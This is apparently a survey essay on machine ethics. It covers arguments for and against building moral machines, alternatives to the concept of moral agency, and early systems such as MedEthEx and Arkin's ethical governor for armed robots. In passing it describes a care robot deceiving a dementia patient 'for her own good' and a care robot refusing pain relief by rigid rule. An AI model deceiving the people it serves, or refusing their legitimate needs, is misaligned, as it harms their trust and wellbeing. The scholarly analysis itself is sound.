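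Rosas makes a more ambitious version of the argument. AlphaGo is harmless because it has learned only Go. A robot that could move around freely and learn about anything, including how people hurt one another, would be dangerous if it had not learned that harm is bad. Rosas thinks it would make no sense to stop such a robot from learning moral rules, since it might then protect itself no matter how much it harmed others. This is a good reason to want very general machines to have some moral constraints. But it assumes that someone will build them, so it cannot persuade a critic who thinks that nobody should.

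### Trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists expect people to trust robots more if the robots have moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public would be trusting. If it is the algorithm, people need to see how it works. If it is the designers, there needs to be a code of conduct for them, and if it is the development process, there needs to be something like fair-trade certification for coffee. None of these measures requires a moral robot. They also doubt that we can trust a machine, as opposed to relying on it, because we feel betrayed when a friend lets us down but only disappointed when a car does. Finally, they find it inconsistent to promote moral machines both because robots are unpredictable and because we will trust them.

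Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on predicting what someone will do from trust based on knowing why they do it. Moral reasoning could reduce trust based on prediction while increasing trust based on knowing why. For example, a bomb that might not explode if it detects a child is less predictable than an ordinary bomb, but we understand what it is doing and prefer it. They also mention a care robot that, perhaps acting on a moral principle, deceives a patient with dementia into taking her medicine for her own good. Her family might trust the robot less as a result. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust is not an argument for or against building such machines.

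Winfield shares the critics' doubts, and notes that nobody had run field trials to test whether people trust ethical robots more. Winfield would rather have robots that can explain themselves, so that an elderly woman can ask her care robot why it has just done something, or what it would do if she fell, and get a plain answer. If it then behaves as she expects, she may come to trust it, whether or not it reasons about ethics. In any case, trust is good only when the robot deserves it.

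Another reason given for building moral machines is to prevent people from misusing robots. In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar talks his robot into helping him steal again, and a robot with morals might have refused. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that machines which refuse orders restrict human freedom, and that it is often unclear which orders are immoral. In their example, a woman has been drinking at home with her partner when he becomes violent. She runs to her car, but a breath-testing device detects the alcohol and the engine will not start.

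The example counts more against their own position. The device is exactly the kind of safe machine they recommend, and it traps her because it responds only to alcohol. Formosa and Ryan ask whether that is better than a car able to consider her reasons. Poulsen would not make the device an artificial moral agent, because it might then have to choose between two dangerous options. A simpler remedy would be a button that starts the car in an emergency and alerts the police. That would leave the moral decision with the woman, who has much more information about it than the car has.

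Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also ask whether a robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine, and the defenders give different answers. Formosa and Ryan say it usually should, because we do not normally override adults' choices for the sake of their health. Poulsen says a care robot should put wellbeing ahead of pleasure. Neely thinks it depends on what the robot is for. It should probably refuse if its owner has asked it to look after her health, but if it only makes up for her limited mobility, it should fetch the wine as a grabbing stick would. If she were dying and the aim was to keep her comfortable, even a robot meant to look after her health might bring it.

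Neely considers misuse a bad reason for building moral machines, since people can drop any heavy object on someone's head, yet we don't insist that all objects be light. Winfield warns that moral machines may be easier to misuse, because changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one. There is a case for robots that refuse some orders, but their refusals are reliable only if the people who can edit their rules are trustworthy.

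### Better judgement and better theories

Some enthusiasts expect machines to be morally better than we are. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few human beings live as moral saints but that a robot could, and the philosopher Eric Dietrich has proposed that humanity should make way for better machines. More modestly, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that military robots would not rape or pillage. That is a real advantage, but it is not evidence of moral reasoning, because weapons that cannot reason, such as torpedoes, do not rape or pillage either.

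Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that machines could be better at ethics only if there were moral truths to measure them against and we knew what those truths were. Philosophers dispute both conditions. If a machine produced a previously unknown moral truth, we would have to accept it on faith. Consistency alone would not make a machine better at ethics, since it might make the same mistake every time. Good moral judgement may also require emotions, which machines lack.

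The demand for moral truth is excessive. We can say that one judge is fairer than another without a theory of what makes moral claims true, because we agree about many of the cases. Rosas makes a similar point about human rights, which few sceptics would dismiss as a fiction. Like Gogoshin, Rosas also thinks that people usually behave badly out of selfishness or favouritism rather than ignorance, so a machine without those temptations might do better even if it knew no more than we do. Formosa and Ryan add that a driver can only react in the second before a crash, whereas a car may have time to take moral considerations into account. But the car's advantage is speed, and engineers who had thought about crashes in advance could give it the same advantage with a fixed rule.

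The defenders lack evidence. Winfield, who has built minimally ethical robots, says they are in no sense better than people at moral reasoning, and he is not persuaded that even full ethical agents would be. In a later experiment by Aharoni, readers rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above other people's, but the experiment did not test conduct.

The last reason for building moral machines is that we would learn about morality by trying. Gips hoped that programmers would uncover the hidden assumptions in ethical theories. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people do not reason by applying theories. Psychologists have found that emotions and irrelevant features of a situation influence our moral judgements, so a machine that applied a theory would teach us little about human morality.

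This reply leaves out what we might learn from a machine about the theories themselves. If a program that follows a principle recommends something appalling, we have learned something about the principle, whether or not people actually think that way. Formosa and Ryan report that Anderson and Anderson used machine learning to extract from experts' judgements a principle of medical ethics that nobody had explicitly stated before. We may learn more from it about those experts than about what is right, but that is still worth knowing. Neely instead values the work because it draws attention to choices we rarely consider. Any driver could face an unavoidable crash and have to choose what to hit, but most of us never think about that choice until an engineer has to specify it.

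A researcher can learn all this in a laboratory. This reason therefore withstands the critique, but it is not a reason to sell moral machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins need not object to it, since they want academics to have time to study the subject.

### The moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that a halt to commercial development would protect buyers, other people affected by the robots, and society. In 2019, Winfield called a halt premature because no commercial development had begun. A halt would have more effect today, when companies sell language models that discuss moral problems with users.

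In 2020 the philosopher Bartek Chomanski replied that the critique does not justify a moratorium. He argues that it is paternalistic to ban the machines to protect people who want to buy them, and that the law has milder remedies if the worry is that sellers will mislead buyers. We do not ban naive self-help books, although people stake their happiness on them. Nor is it obvious that we should ban breath-testing locks because one of them may trap a woman in danger. Chomanski also gives weight to the freedom of those who make the machines, since a ban would limit what work they may do.

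Chomanski is right that we do not normally need a good reason to be allowed to make things. If van Wynsberghe and Robbins have refuted every argument for moral machines, they have shown that buying one is unwise, but the law permits many unwise purchases. The charge that a ban would be paternalistic applies to a companion robot that a man buys for himself. It applies less well when a machine affects people who did not choose it, such as a pedestrian in the path of a car or a patient with dementia whose son chose her care robot. For them, the question is whether the machine is good enough, and a regulator could ask for proof of that without banning all moral machines.

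### Whether morality permits building them

Other critics think it would be wrong to build moral machines even if they worked. Both sides cite the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, but they describe his argument differently. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, he considers the project pointless because people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. Formosa and Ryan treat his Kantian argument as a version of the worry that we would be making slaves.

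In a 2009 paper, Tonkens challenges machine ethicists to find an ethical theory that engineers can put into a machine and that also permits them to build the machine. He says people had often asked whether a theory could be implemented, but never whether it should be. He then argues that Kant's ethics, one of the leading candidates, fails this test.

White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents Tonkens's argument as a dilemma. For Kant, a moral agent must be rational and free. If engineers build a machine whose every action follows from the rules they gave it, it is not free, so they have not made a Kantian moral agent. Tonkens's example is a military robot that cannot hold its fire when it receives a sound order to shoot. If the engineers do make a free machine, they have made it to be used, and Kant forbids treating such a being merely as a means. They would also owe it respect and rights like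 ours, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists do not want to grant.

A critic can resist the first half of the dilemma by denying that a free agent must be able to do wrong. Rosas hopes that machines will have what Kant called a holy will, which always follows the moral law because nothing tempts it to do otherwise. Kant thought that God had such a will and was free. But Kant also held that a free being gives itself the moral law, and engineers would have given this machine its law. Tonkens can still say that the machine only obeys the law, unless it could come to endorse that law by its own reasoning.

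Formosa and Ryan reply to the second half of the objection, that such machines would be beings we must not enslave, by pointing out that the same is true of the people babies become. They say this is a reason to treat babies well, not a reason never to have any. The comparison favours manufacturers, because parents do not usually have a child in order to sell her labour. A company that designed a person for that purpose would be doing something much closer to what Kant condemned. It could set the machine free, but then it could not sell the machine's labour. White accepts that the right kind of machine would have rights, and argues that we are morally required to create it.

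Tonkens also says that without consistency between the ethics and the engineering, the result would not be a genuine ethical robot, but this does not follow. A child whose father deceived her mother into having her can still grow up to be honest. Tonkens's argument works better against the builders, because someone who installs Kant's ethics in a machine presumably thinks Kant was right, and should not break Kant's rules to do it. In 2012 Tonkens argued that virtue ethics does not permit creating virtuous machines either.

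Formosa and Ryan also report a utilitarian version: the billions needed to develop moral machines might do more good in hospitals or schools. They answer that we do not require proof that other research is the best possible use of the money. Most of us do not, but a consistent utilitarian does, so the reply will not satisfy the people who find the argument appealing.

The argument that van Wynsberghe and Robbins attribute to Tonkens is easier to answer, because people also have to act despite disagreeing about ethics. Formosa and Ryan point out that killing for fun is wrong under every plausible ethical theory, and that there is broad agreement on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. Disagreement therefore limits what we should let machines decide, but it doesn't show that they should decide nothing.

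### Losing moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns that people could lose moral skills to machines, as weavers lost their skills when machines took over weaving. She calls this moral deskilling. Her view, which owes much to Aristotle, is that we become brave or considerate by repeatedly facing situations that call for these virtues. A soldier learns when to use force by having to decide, and a nurse learns patience by looking after difficult patients. If machines take over this work, people may never acquire the virtues, even if they supervise the machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that moral practice may be part of living well, so we could have reason to keep making our own moral decisions even if machines made better ones.

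Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates's complaint that writing would make people forgetful, which Poulsen says nobody has shown to be true. Poulsen adds that people will still need moral skill to deal with one another. Neely expects us to use moral machines as we use calculators, for some tasks and not for others. Neither reply quite meets Vallor's point, which is about particular skills. If a robot has handled every refusal of treatment since a nurse qualified, she may be wise about her friends and still not know what to do when the robot breaks down and a patient refuses.

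Formosa and Ryan take the loss of moral skill more seriously. They would limit how many moral tasks we hand over to machines, especially in care work, and suggest that people could practise in games and simulations. But they think it would be perverse to reject a better decision-maker just to go on making worse decisions ourselves. If a machine would save a patient whom a trainee would let die, the trainee's moral education is a poor reason not to use it. The loss of skill matters more when the stakes are lower or the machine is only slightly better.

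The deskilling objection, however, also applies to machines that don't reason morally. A robot that feeds and lifts patients without moral reasoning still takes away the nurse's practice in being patient, and so does a safe machine that follows a fixed rule about refusals. Vallor gives us a reason to be careful about which human work we automate, even with the safe robots that van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer.

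### A dispute about machines and about a word

Fossa thinks that van Wynsberghe and Robbins have misunderstood what most machine ethicists are trying to build. In his view, their criticisms apply to claims that a machine could be the equal of a human moral agent, but mostly don't apply to a tool that does its task within limits that matter morally to the people around it. He doubts that Tonkens or Johnson would object to such a tool, and he would prefer to avoid the word "agent". Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, goes further and calls the argument over whether to call a machine "moral" or "safe" a matter of semantics, since the machine may behave the same in either case.

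Byford is largely right about the driverless car. Someone has to decide how it should behave in a crash, and once they have, it matters little whether we call the result ethics or safety.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to the word "moral" itself. Following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they call it a linguistic Trojan horse because it brings in human concepts that have nothing to do with how a computer works. They fear that people will think a moral robot cares about them, and that companies will profit from the mistake. Neely replies that utilitarian and Kantian ethics do not require feelings, so calling a machine moral need not suggest that it has any. This is true of the theories, but few of the people who will live with care robots know them. Anderson and Anderson agree with the critics that it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into thinking that a robot has feelings for them. The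 two sides could settle this part of the dispute by agreeing on what manufacturers may say in their advertisements.

They would still disagree about the woman who refuses her medicine. A robot that weighs her wishes against her health is reasoning about more than safety, so it meets van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition of an artificial moral agent, whether or not it is anyone's equal. Their claim that moral reasoning adds no important function to a robot is probably false in this case. Preventing harm is therefore still a reason to build such machines if harm includes overriding someone's wishes, but only for work in which designers cannot settle the moral questions in advance and no suitable person is available to decide.

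Researchers could test how much the extra function helps by giving some patients a robot that calls a nurse after every refusal, and others a robot that judges when to remind, when to call and when to leave the patient alone. If the second robot reduced unwanted calls without increasing the number of dangerous missed doses, machine ethicists would have the better reason for building such machines that van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked for. If it did no better, a hospital would have little reason to prefer it.

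## Proposals to replace the question of machine moral agency

A hospital could run that trial without deciding whether either robot was a moral agent. Some philosophers think we can make most practical decisions about machines without settling that question, and that we should ask a different one instead. Their proposed replacements are easier to compare when applied to the same case.

An elderly woman lives with a care robot that hands out her painkillers. One evening she asks for a tablet. The robot's record shows that she has already had the daily limit of eight, so it refuses and says in a gentle voice that it is sorry. But two of the eight tablets had rolled under the bed. The robot could have called the night nurse, but the care company had turned off non-emergency calls because the nurse was getting too many. The woman spends the night in severe pain.

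### How the machine appears

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, proposes asking how a robot appears to people. Like Floridi and Sanders, he wants to avoid having to find out what goes on inside a machine. But he thinks they lower the standard for moral agency too far, and that their talk of "systems" ignores how people experience robots. He would keep the ordinary idea of a moral agent, who acts freely and knows right from wrong, and apply it to anything that appears to fit. In his view, we already do this with one another. Nobody checks that a colleague is conscious before blaming her for breaking a promise, and a court that asks whether a man acted freely can only reconstruct the crime from his behavior.

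Coeckelbergh calls the agency and responsibility we ascribe to robots based on how they appear to us "virtual". If a robot appeared to be free, rational and aware of right and wrong, we would be justified in holding it virtually responsible, whatever was happening inside it. The blame would be virtual too, so the robot would only need to look unhappy when scolded. This avoids Sparrow's problem that nobody can punish a machine that does not suffer. But Coeckelbergh doubts that we should stage such punishments, because indulging a wish for revenge might make society less humane.

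In 2009 he thought that no robot appeared to be a moral agent and engineers were unlikely to build one that did in the near future. Until they do, he says, we should blame users and designers, who must show that they were not responsible. If the woman's robot says it is sorry in the same words whenever its battery runs low, she is unlikely to see it as someone who made a decision, and the company and the manufacturer will have to answer for the pain she suffered that night. If the robot instead discusses the refusal with her the next morning, admits that it should have looked under the bed, and looks there the next time, it might appear to be a moral agent, and she could rightly hold it virtually responsible. Language models have made such a robot much easier to build.

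The trouble with relying on a robot's appearance is that manufacturers design it. Coeckelbergh accepts this, and says that an illusion of moral agency is enough to justify holding characters in virtual worlds virtually responsible. A company might therefore shift some of the blame by giving its robot a remorseful voice, without changing how the robot handles medicine. By contrast, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (Bryson, 2016) includes principles that Bryson helped to write for a British research council. Under these principles, designers should not make robots that deceive vulnerable users, and it should be clear to people that a robot is a machine.

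Coeckelbergh could reply that we can judge appearances well or badly, since he thinks some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others. But it is hard to explain why one is more adequate without mentioning what really happened. If a jury learns that a man was sleepwalking when he hit his wife, it changes its mind because of what this shows about his state at the time. Likewise, the woman may want to know whether the robot's apology is connected to what it will do tomorrow. She is then asking what the robot is like, which is the question the proposal was meant to replace. Coeckelbergh is right that she can answer it only from evidence, but evidence can show that an appearance was misleading.

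### Who draws the line

David Gunkel's book *The Machine Question* (2012) objects to drawing a line between those who count morally and those who do not. According to Coeckelbergh's review, *David J. Gunkel* (2012), Gunkel argues that whenever philosophers choose a criterion for membership of the moral community, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, they also create outsiders whom the members may use as they like. These outsiders have long been called "machines". Descartes, for example, compared animals to machines to separate them from human beings. Simply admitting robots would not satisfy Gunkel, because a longer list of members still leaves something out.

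Gunkel draws instead on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that ethics begins when someone confronts us and demands a response, before we have decided what kind of being we are dealing with. Levinas called this encounter the face of the other. On this view, people become agents and patients only through the encounter. Levinas was thinking of human beings, but Gunkel suggests that anything, including a machine, might take on a face.

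In the case of the care robot, Gunkel would ask who or what in the flat makes a claim on us, and whether we have ruled anything out in advance. This question is at least as useful for thinking about the woman as about the robot. The care company had decided beforehand what would count as an emergency, so nobody was there to respond when she was in pain.

It is much less clear what we learn about the robot by asking the question. Coeckelbergh complains that Gunkel never explains what it would mean for a machine to have a face. People came to take animals seriously partly because they knew how other people hurt animals, and we have no comparable experience of hurting machines. Coeckelbergh also finds Gunkel inconsistent, because Gunkel criticises human beings for appointing themselves the judges of who counts but ends by saying that we alone are responsible for deciding who belongs.

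Allen, in a review of Gunkel's book *The Machine Question* that has the same title, objects that the book gives no practical advice. Someone has to decide what the robot should do when a patient asks for a ninth tablet, and hearing that the question of the machine can never be resolved does not help. Gunkel replies that we can have ethical guidelines as long as we treat them as provisional. That is sensible, but we still have to find the guidelines elsewhere.

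Gunkel also criticises Wallach and Allen for discussing artificial moral agents without properly addressing whether machines are moral patients. He thinks it unrealistic to suppose that something could be an agent without being a patient. Allen replies that a surgeon can be good at operating without ever having had an operation. Morality may not work like surgery, but Gunkel needs an argument that it doesn't. We can ask whether the robot should have given the woman a tablet without first asking whether anyone could wrong the robot.

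### Sharing morality with technology

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek asks how technologies shape what people perceive and choose. His main example in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008) is the scans that doctors offer to pregnant women. These scans influence how parents see the foetus, though they seem only to show what is already there. A scan shows the foetus apart from the mother's body and as large as a newborn, which encourages the parents to see it as a separate person. It also measures the foetus for signs of disease, which makes it a possible patient. Once scans are available, parents face a decision that earlier parents did not, and refusing the scan is also a decision.

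An early scan gives only the risk that a child has Down's syndrome. To be certain, the woman needs a further test, in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb. Verbeek puts the risk that this test causes a miscarriage at about 1 in 250. Suppose a thousand couples each learn from the scan that their risk is 1 in 1,000, and all of them have the test. About one couple will find out that their child has the syndrome, and about four will lose a child who almost certainly did not have it. Parents have to choose whether to have the further test because of the scan, although nobody designed the scanner to present them with that choice.

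Verbeek concludes that people and technologies share moral agency, not that a scanner could be a moral agent on its own. Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018) explain in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* that he attributes moral agency to combinations of people and technology, and wants to give up the idea of the human being as the "prime mover" who starts every moral action. He doesn't think this leaves people helpless because, following Michel Foucault, he holds that freedom consists in how we deal with the things that shape us. Parents who understand what a scan does can choose to use it only to find out the due date, or to have every test.

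On this view, the care robot changed the situation before it refused anything. If the tablets had been in a drawer, the woman would have decided about the ninth one herself. Because the robot keeps them, she has to ask, and the robot can go by its record instead of her memory. The nurse may look at the same record in the morning and see her as a patient who received all her medicine. Verbeek would encourage the woman and the company to discuss these effects before the robot arrived, and perhaps to agree that it would lock away only the most dangerous drugs. An engineer who checked only whether the robot counted tablets correctly would miss these effects.

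The proposal makes it harder to say who should answer for the woman's pain. Aaron Smith, whose objection Verbeek reports, argued that even in very complicated situations there is always a human prime mover, though he may be hard to find. Verbeek replies that insisting on a human prime mover fails to take the moral importance of technology seriously. But we can accept everything Verbeek says about how scanners influence parents and still hold only people responsible. An advertisement may influence what a man buys without sharing responsibility for the purchase.

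Fritz and Brandt (2019), in *Verteilte Moral in Zeiten von KI?* ("Distributed morality in the age of AI?"), test this kind of view on the Volkswagen diesel scandal. A small control unit in the cars detected standard emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Fritz and Brandt find it odd that the public search for culprits hardly mentioned the unit. Even so, they conclude that calling such a device an agent makes it harder to establish who is responsible, and that we should keep the term for human beings.

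### Moral factors

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, tries to keep what is right in Verbeek's view without calling artefacts agents. Brey thinks we should judge a concept by whether it highlights something important without hiding something else. Calling a speed bump a moral agent highlights how it makes drivers slow down, as a police officer would. But it hides that the officer, unlike the speed bump, has reasons, can think about what is right, and can deserve praise or blame. We can only rebuild or remove a speed bump, not argue with it as we could with an officer.

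Brey therefore proposes a "structural ethics" alongside the ordinary ethics of individuals. It studies whole networks of people and things, asks how they produce good or bad results, and recommends ways to rearrange them. A moral factor is anything in the network that helps determine a moral result or influences how someone behaves. The term covers people as well as things, so it is broader than Johnson's "moral entities". A factor is positive or negative relative to some moral principle, and it is intentional if someone meant it to have that effect and accidental if not. If the principle is that people should drive safely, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that slows drivers down is an accidental one. Oil that someone spills to make cars skid is an intentional negative factor.

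The care robot example shows why factors have to be relative to a principle. The robot's limit of eight tablets is an intentional positive factor under the principle that nobody should take an overdose, but an accidental negative factor under the principle that patients should not suffer needlessly, since nobody wanted the woman to be in pain. The company's decision to turn off the calls is another accidental negative factor. Brey would look for the best change to the whole arrangement. A sensor that detected whether she had swallowed each tablet might help, but letting the robot call the nurse about pain might be simpler.

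This is a good method for preventing the next bad night, but it does not show who is to blame for the last one. Its list of factors includes both the manager who turned off the calls and the gap under the bed. Brey says that only people can be responsible, and that the analysis helps us divide responsibility among them, much as Nyholm's responsibility networks do. But to pick out the manager and not the bed, we have to know which factors are moral agents. Structural ethics relies on individual ethics for this, and individual ethics uses the traditional concept of moral agency.

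That is no problem for speed bumps, because hardly anyone thinks they can deliberate. At the end of the paper, however, Brey turns to robots that might be able to reason about what is right and explain their decisions. Brey accepts that some of them could meet two of the usual conditions for moral agency, because they could deliberate about morality and people would expect them to behave well. They would not be fully responsible, because they lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. Brey suggests calling them "quasi-moral agents". To decide which robots deserve this label, we would have to settle most of the disagreements between Johnson, Himma and the functionalists. Structural ethics therefore replaces the question of moral agency for simple artefacts, but the question remains for the machines that prompted it.

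### A decision about what to build

Bryson, a computer scientist, thinks there is nothing to discover about whether robots are moral agents or patients, because people make both the robots and the ethical systems that classify them. A society could decide to treat robots as moral patients, as some societies already do with certain books and flags. She asks whether it should, and who would benefit. We can adjust robots to suit our ethics as well as our ethics to suit robots, whereas with a new kind of animal we can only adjust our ethics.

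Bryson concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". She wants an ethical system to be coherent and to disturb existing norms as little as possible, and she can think of few benefits to people from treating robots as agents or patients. Having created beings to whom we owe something might flatter us, and treating robots this way might one day be a simpler way to control very complex machines. The main drawback is that companies and governments would find it easier to escape responsibility. Customers might also spend money on a robot when their children or parents need that money. The robots would lose nothing if we never gave them the capacity to suffer or to long for higher status, unless we think that beings nobody has built have rights.

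For Bryson, the care robot is a product, and the people who made and operate it are responsible for what it does. Someone who loses control of a dog or a car can be guilty of negligence, and the care company may likewise have been negligent when it turned off the calls. Bryson would not necessarily forbid the robot's gentle voice, because people can enjoy a character they know is fictional. But the woman or her family should be able to look up how the robot works and learn that it is not actually sorry.

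This advice is useful to someone who has not yet built anything, but less useful if a company ignores it and builds a robot that suffers. People could then decide that they owed the robot nothing, but it would still suffer, and many of us would think they had made a mistake. Bryson's theory leaves little room for such mistakes. She says that societies like to see the end of legal slavery as a correction, in line with principles that were always true, but that it is better to think of ethics as changing with society. In the abstract of the paper's 2018 version, she states her assumption that ethics is the set of behaviour that maintains a society. But slave-owning societies maintained themselves for centuries, and most of us think they were wrong about what they owed to slaves. If they were, a society could also be wrong about what it owes to robots.

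Engineers also need to know which machines would be agents or patients to avoid building them. Bryson thinks we can remain agnostic about whether machines have experiences because we can leave suffering out, as she says existing systems do. But if we don't know which machines have experiences, we can't be sure that none of them suffers.

Bryson's definition of agency raises the same difficulty. An action is moral if the agent had more than one option, society considers one of them better than the others, and the agent can recognise which one it is and act accordingly. Bryson intends this to include some animals, such as a trained dog that disobeys. A robot that can tell when it ought to call the nurse also seems to qualify. She resists this by adding that a machine acts of its own volition only if its workings are so obscure that we cannot predict it and can influence it only by rewards and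 punishments. She does not think this is true of machines that learn, because engineers understand the general principles of learning. That may be right, but her approach was supposed to make such claims about what machines are like unnecessary.

### Which practices machines should join

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, think the debate about moral agency has become too confused to help anyone decide what to do, partly because its participants may not all mean the same thing by "moral agent". Most of the abilities that critics demand, such as rationality, could consist in dispositions to respond in the right ways, which a machine might have. Even people who insist on consciousness have to judge by behaviour in practice. Both sides might therefore end up treating a machine as a moral agent if it behaved just like one.

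Behdadi and Munthe would ask how far machines should take part in practices in which we normally assume that everyone is a moral agent. They think we could discuss this without using the term "moral agent". For the care robot, this becomes several questions. Should it have the authority to refuse a tablet? Should it have to explain its refusals? Should anyone blame it? We may want to answer yes to one and no to another. To decide, Behdadi and Munthe would consider how valuable the robot's work is, what harm it might do, and how including it would affect the way people treat one another. They also suggest that a machine able to learn and develop might gradually gain a larger part, as children do when they grow up.

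They lean towards counting machines as moral agents in doubtful cases, because they think it is better to include one by mistake than to exclude a real moral agent. This caution may do harm if it helps the care company shift the blame.

Behdadi and Munthe also identify what they call a demarcation problem. Any standard that keeps machines out of a practice may also keep out some people who belong in it. For example, if we include only those who can explain their decisions, a care robot with a language model might qualify, but a man who has lost his speech after a stroke might not. Behdadi and Munthe say they are unsure how serious the problem is.

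We also face the old question when we ask whether a practice is fair. Behdadi and Munthe point out that if social benefit were enough to justify holding someone responsible, we might have to hold small children responsible whenever it was useful. Most people would object that a small child does not understand what she is doing, but understanding was one of the things philosophers disagreed about when they asked whether machines could be moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe say that we can still use the earlier arguments about consciousness, rationality and independence, now as reasons for or against including a machine in a particular practice.

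This makes the dispute more manageable, because different practices require different abilities. To rely on the robot's explanations, the woman needs to know only that they are accurate, for example that it really refused because its record showed eight tablets. Her doctor needs to know how often it makes mistakes and whether it calls someone when it is unsure before letting it decide about a ninth tablet. Neither has to know whether it is conscious. But to decide whether to resent the robot for leaving her in pain, the woman will want to know whether it could have cared about her, and Véliz, Sparrow and the functionalists still disagree about that.

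## How computer scientists took up the idea

Anyone deciding how far to rely on a care robot needs to know how it makes decisions. This is fairly easy to find out for the first machines that researchers called ethical, because they were simple and their builders published the rules. There were also very few of them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two groups that had given moral principles to real robots: their own, and that of computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. Most other work was theory or simulation.

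### A rule learned from four cases

The Andersons started with a program called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. The user entered how much each person would enjoy or dislike the result of an action, from 2 to −2, and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. A party that would very probably delight one student and might mildly annoy a neighbour scored 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5, or 1.1. Jeremy recommended the action with the highest total.

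The Andersons gave up utilitarianism because most ethicists think it could justify killing one person to save several others. Some utilitarians reply that this begs the question, since they deny that their theory needs the exceptions the Andersons want. The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. Ross left it to intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a particular case. The Andersons wanted a program to learn how to decide this from cases on which ethicists agree.

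Their program MedEthEx deals with one dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a doctor has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both options on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. In the first training case, a man refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, because his religion forbids medicine. Accepting his decision scores −2 for avoiding harm, −2 for doing good and +2 for respecting autonomy, since the decision is fully his own. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. Subtracting the second set from the first gives −4, −4 and +3. The Andersons' ethicist judged that the doctor should accept the refusal, so the program learned that respecting a fully autonomous decision can outweigh the other two duties, even when the patient's life is at stake.

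The table gives all four training cases. Each number is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right answer | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
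| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

MedEthEx searched for conditions that fitted every right answer and no wrong one. Under the rule it found, a doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The scoring allows 18 possible cases. In nine of them the refusal is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it. In seven of the other nine, the doctor should try again. Suppose a woman's only reason for refusing an injection that would prevent a mild illness is an irrational fear of needles. The program was not trained on her case, but under the rule the doctor should try again.

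This is a real result, because Ross had offered no such rule. But the hardest question is still left to the doctor. Before MedEthEx can do anything, she has to decide whether a fear of needles makes a refusal less than fully autonomous, which is itself a moral judgement. The program's questions can help her, but it cannot examine the patient.

Anderson and colleagues chose to build an adviser partly because they expected the public to accept it more easily. A doctor could ignore its advice, which preserved "the idea that only human beings will be moral agents". They expected the next step, building machines that act on moral principles themselves, to be more contentious. They later built a small-scale example, a robot that decides when to remind a patient to take her medicine and when to report that she hasn't taken it.

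### A governor for weapons

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was interested from the start in machines that act, especially armed robots. With two colleagues and funding from the United States Army, he designed an "ethical governor" for these robots, named after the device that James Watt used to regulate steam engines. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out.

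The governor allows an attack only if it passes four checks. The sensors must have identified the target with enough certainty. The attack must not break any prohibition in the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, or in the mission's orders. Some order must require the attack. Finally, the harm to civilians and their property must be in proportion to the target's importance. For this last check, the governor searches for the weapon and aiming point that will destroy the target with the least harm. It then uses a table to find how much harm to civilians is allowed for the target's level of military necessity: none at 1, a low level at 2, a medium level at 3 or 4, and a high level at 5.

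Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries count as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. Using invented statistics, the team gave a machine gun a 2 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, a missile 20 per cent and a large bomb 90 per cent. The governor selected the bomb and an aiming point from which the blast would damage neither building, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

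Whoever filled in the table and rated the target had already decided how many bystanders a convoy is worth, so the governor did not really make that decision. If a commander had rated the convoy 1 instead of 2, the same program would have spared the taxi.

Arkin expected robots to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. As Sharkey reports, he argued that a robot need not protect itself, has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement, and is less prone to see what it expects to see. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it. These are good reasons to want such a machine, but the simulation could not show that anyone could build it. In the simulation, the governor received accurate information identifying the soldiers and the cemetery. Arkin assumed that sensors would eventually supply such information in the confusion of a real battle, but obtaining it is most of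 the difficulty of obeying the laws of war.

Matthias, who described the responsibility gap, raised other objections, which Sharkey also reports. The military could override the governor when it considered an attack important enough, so he thought "ethical adviser" would be a better name. He also argued that the governor lacked the autonomy a moral agent needs. It only applies the rules its makers installed, whereas a soldier can refuse an immoral order. The governor blocks attacks that break those rules, including attacks some soldiers would carry out, but it would apply immoral rules just as reliably.

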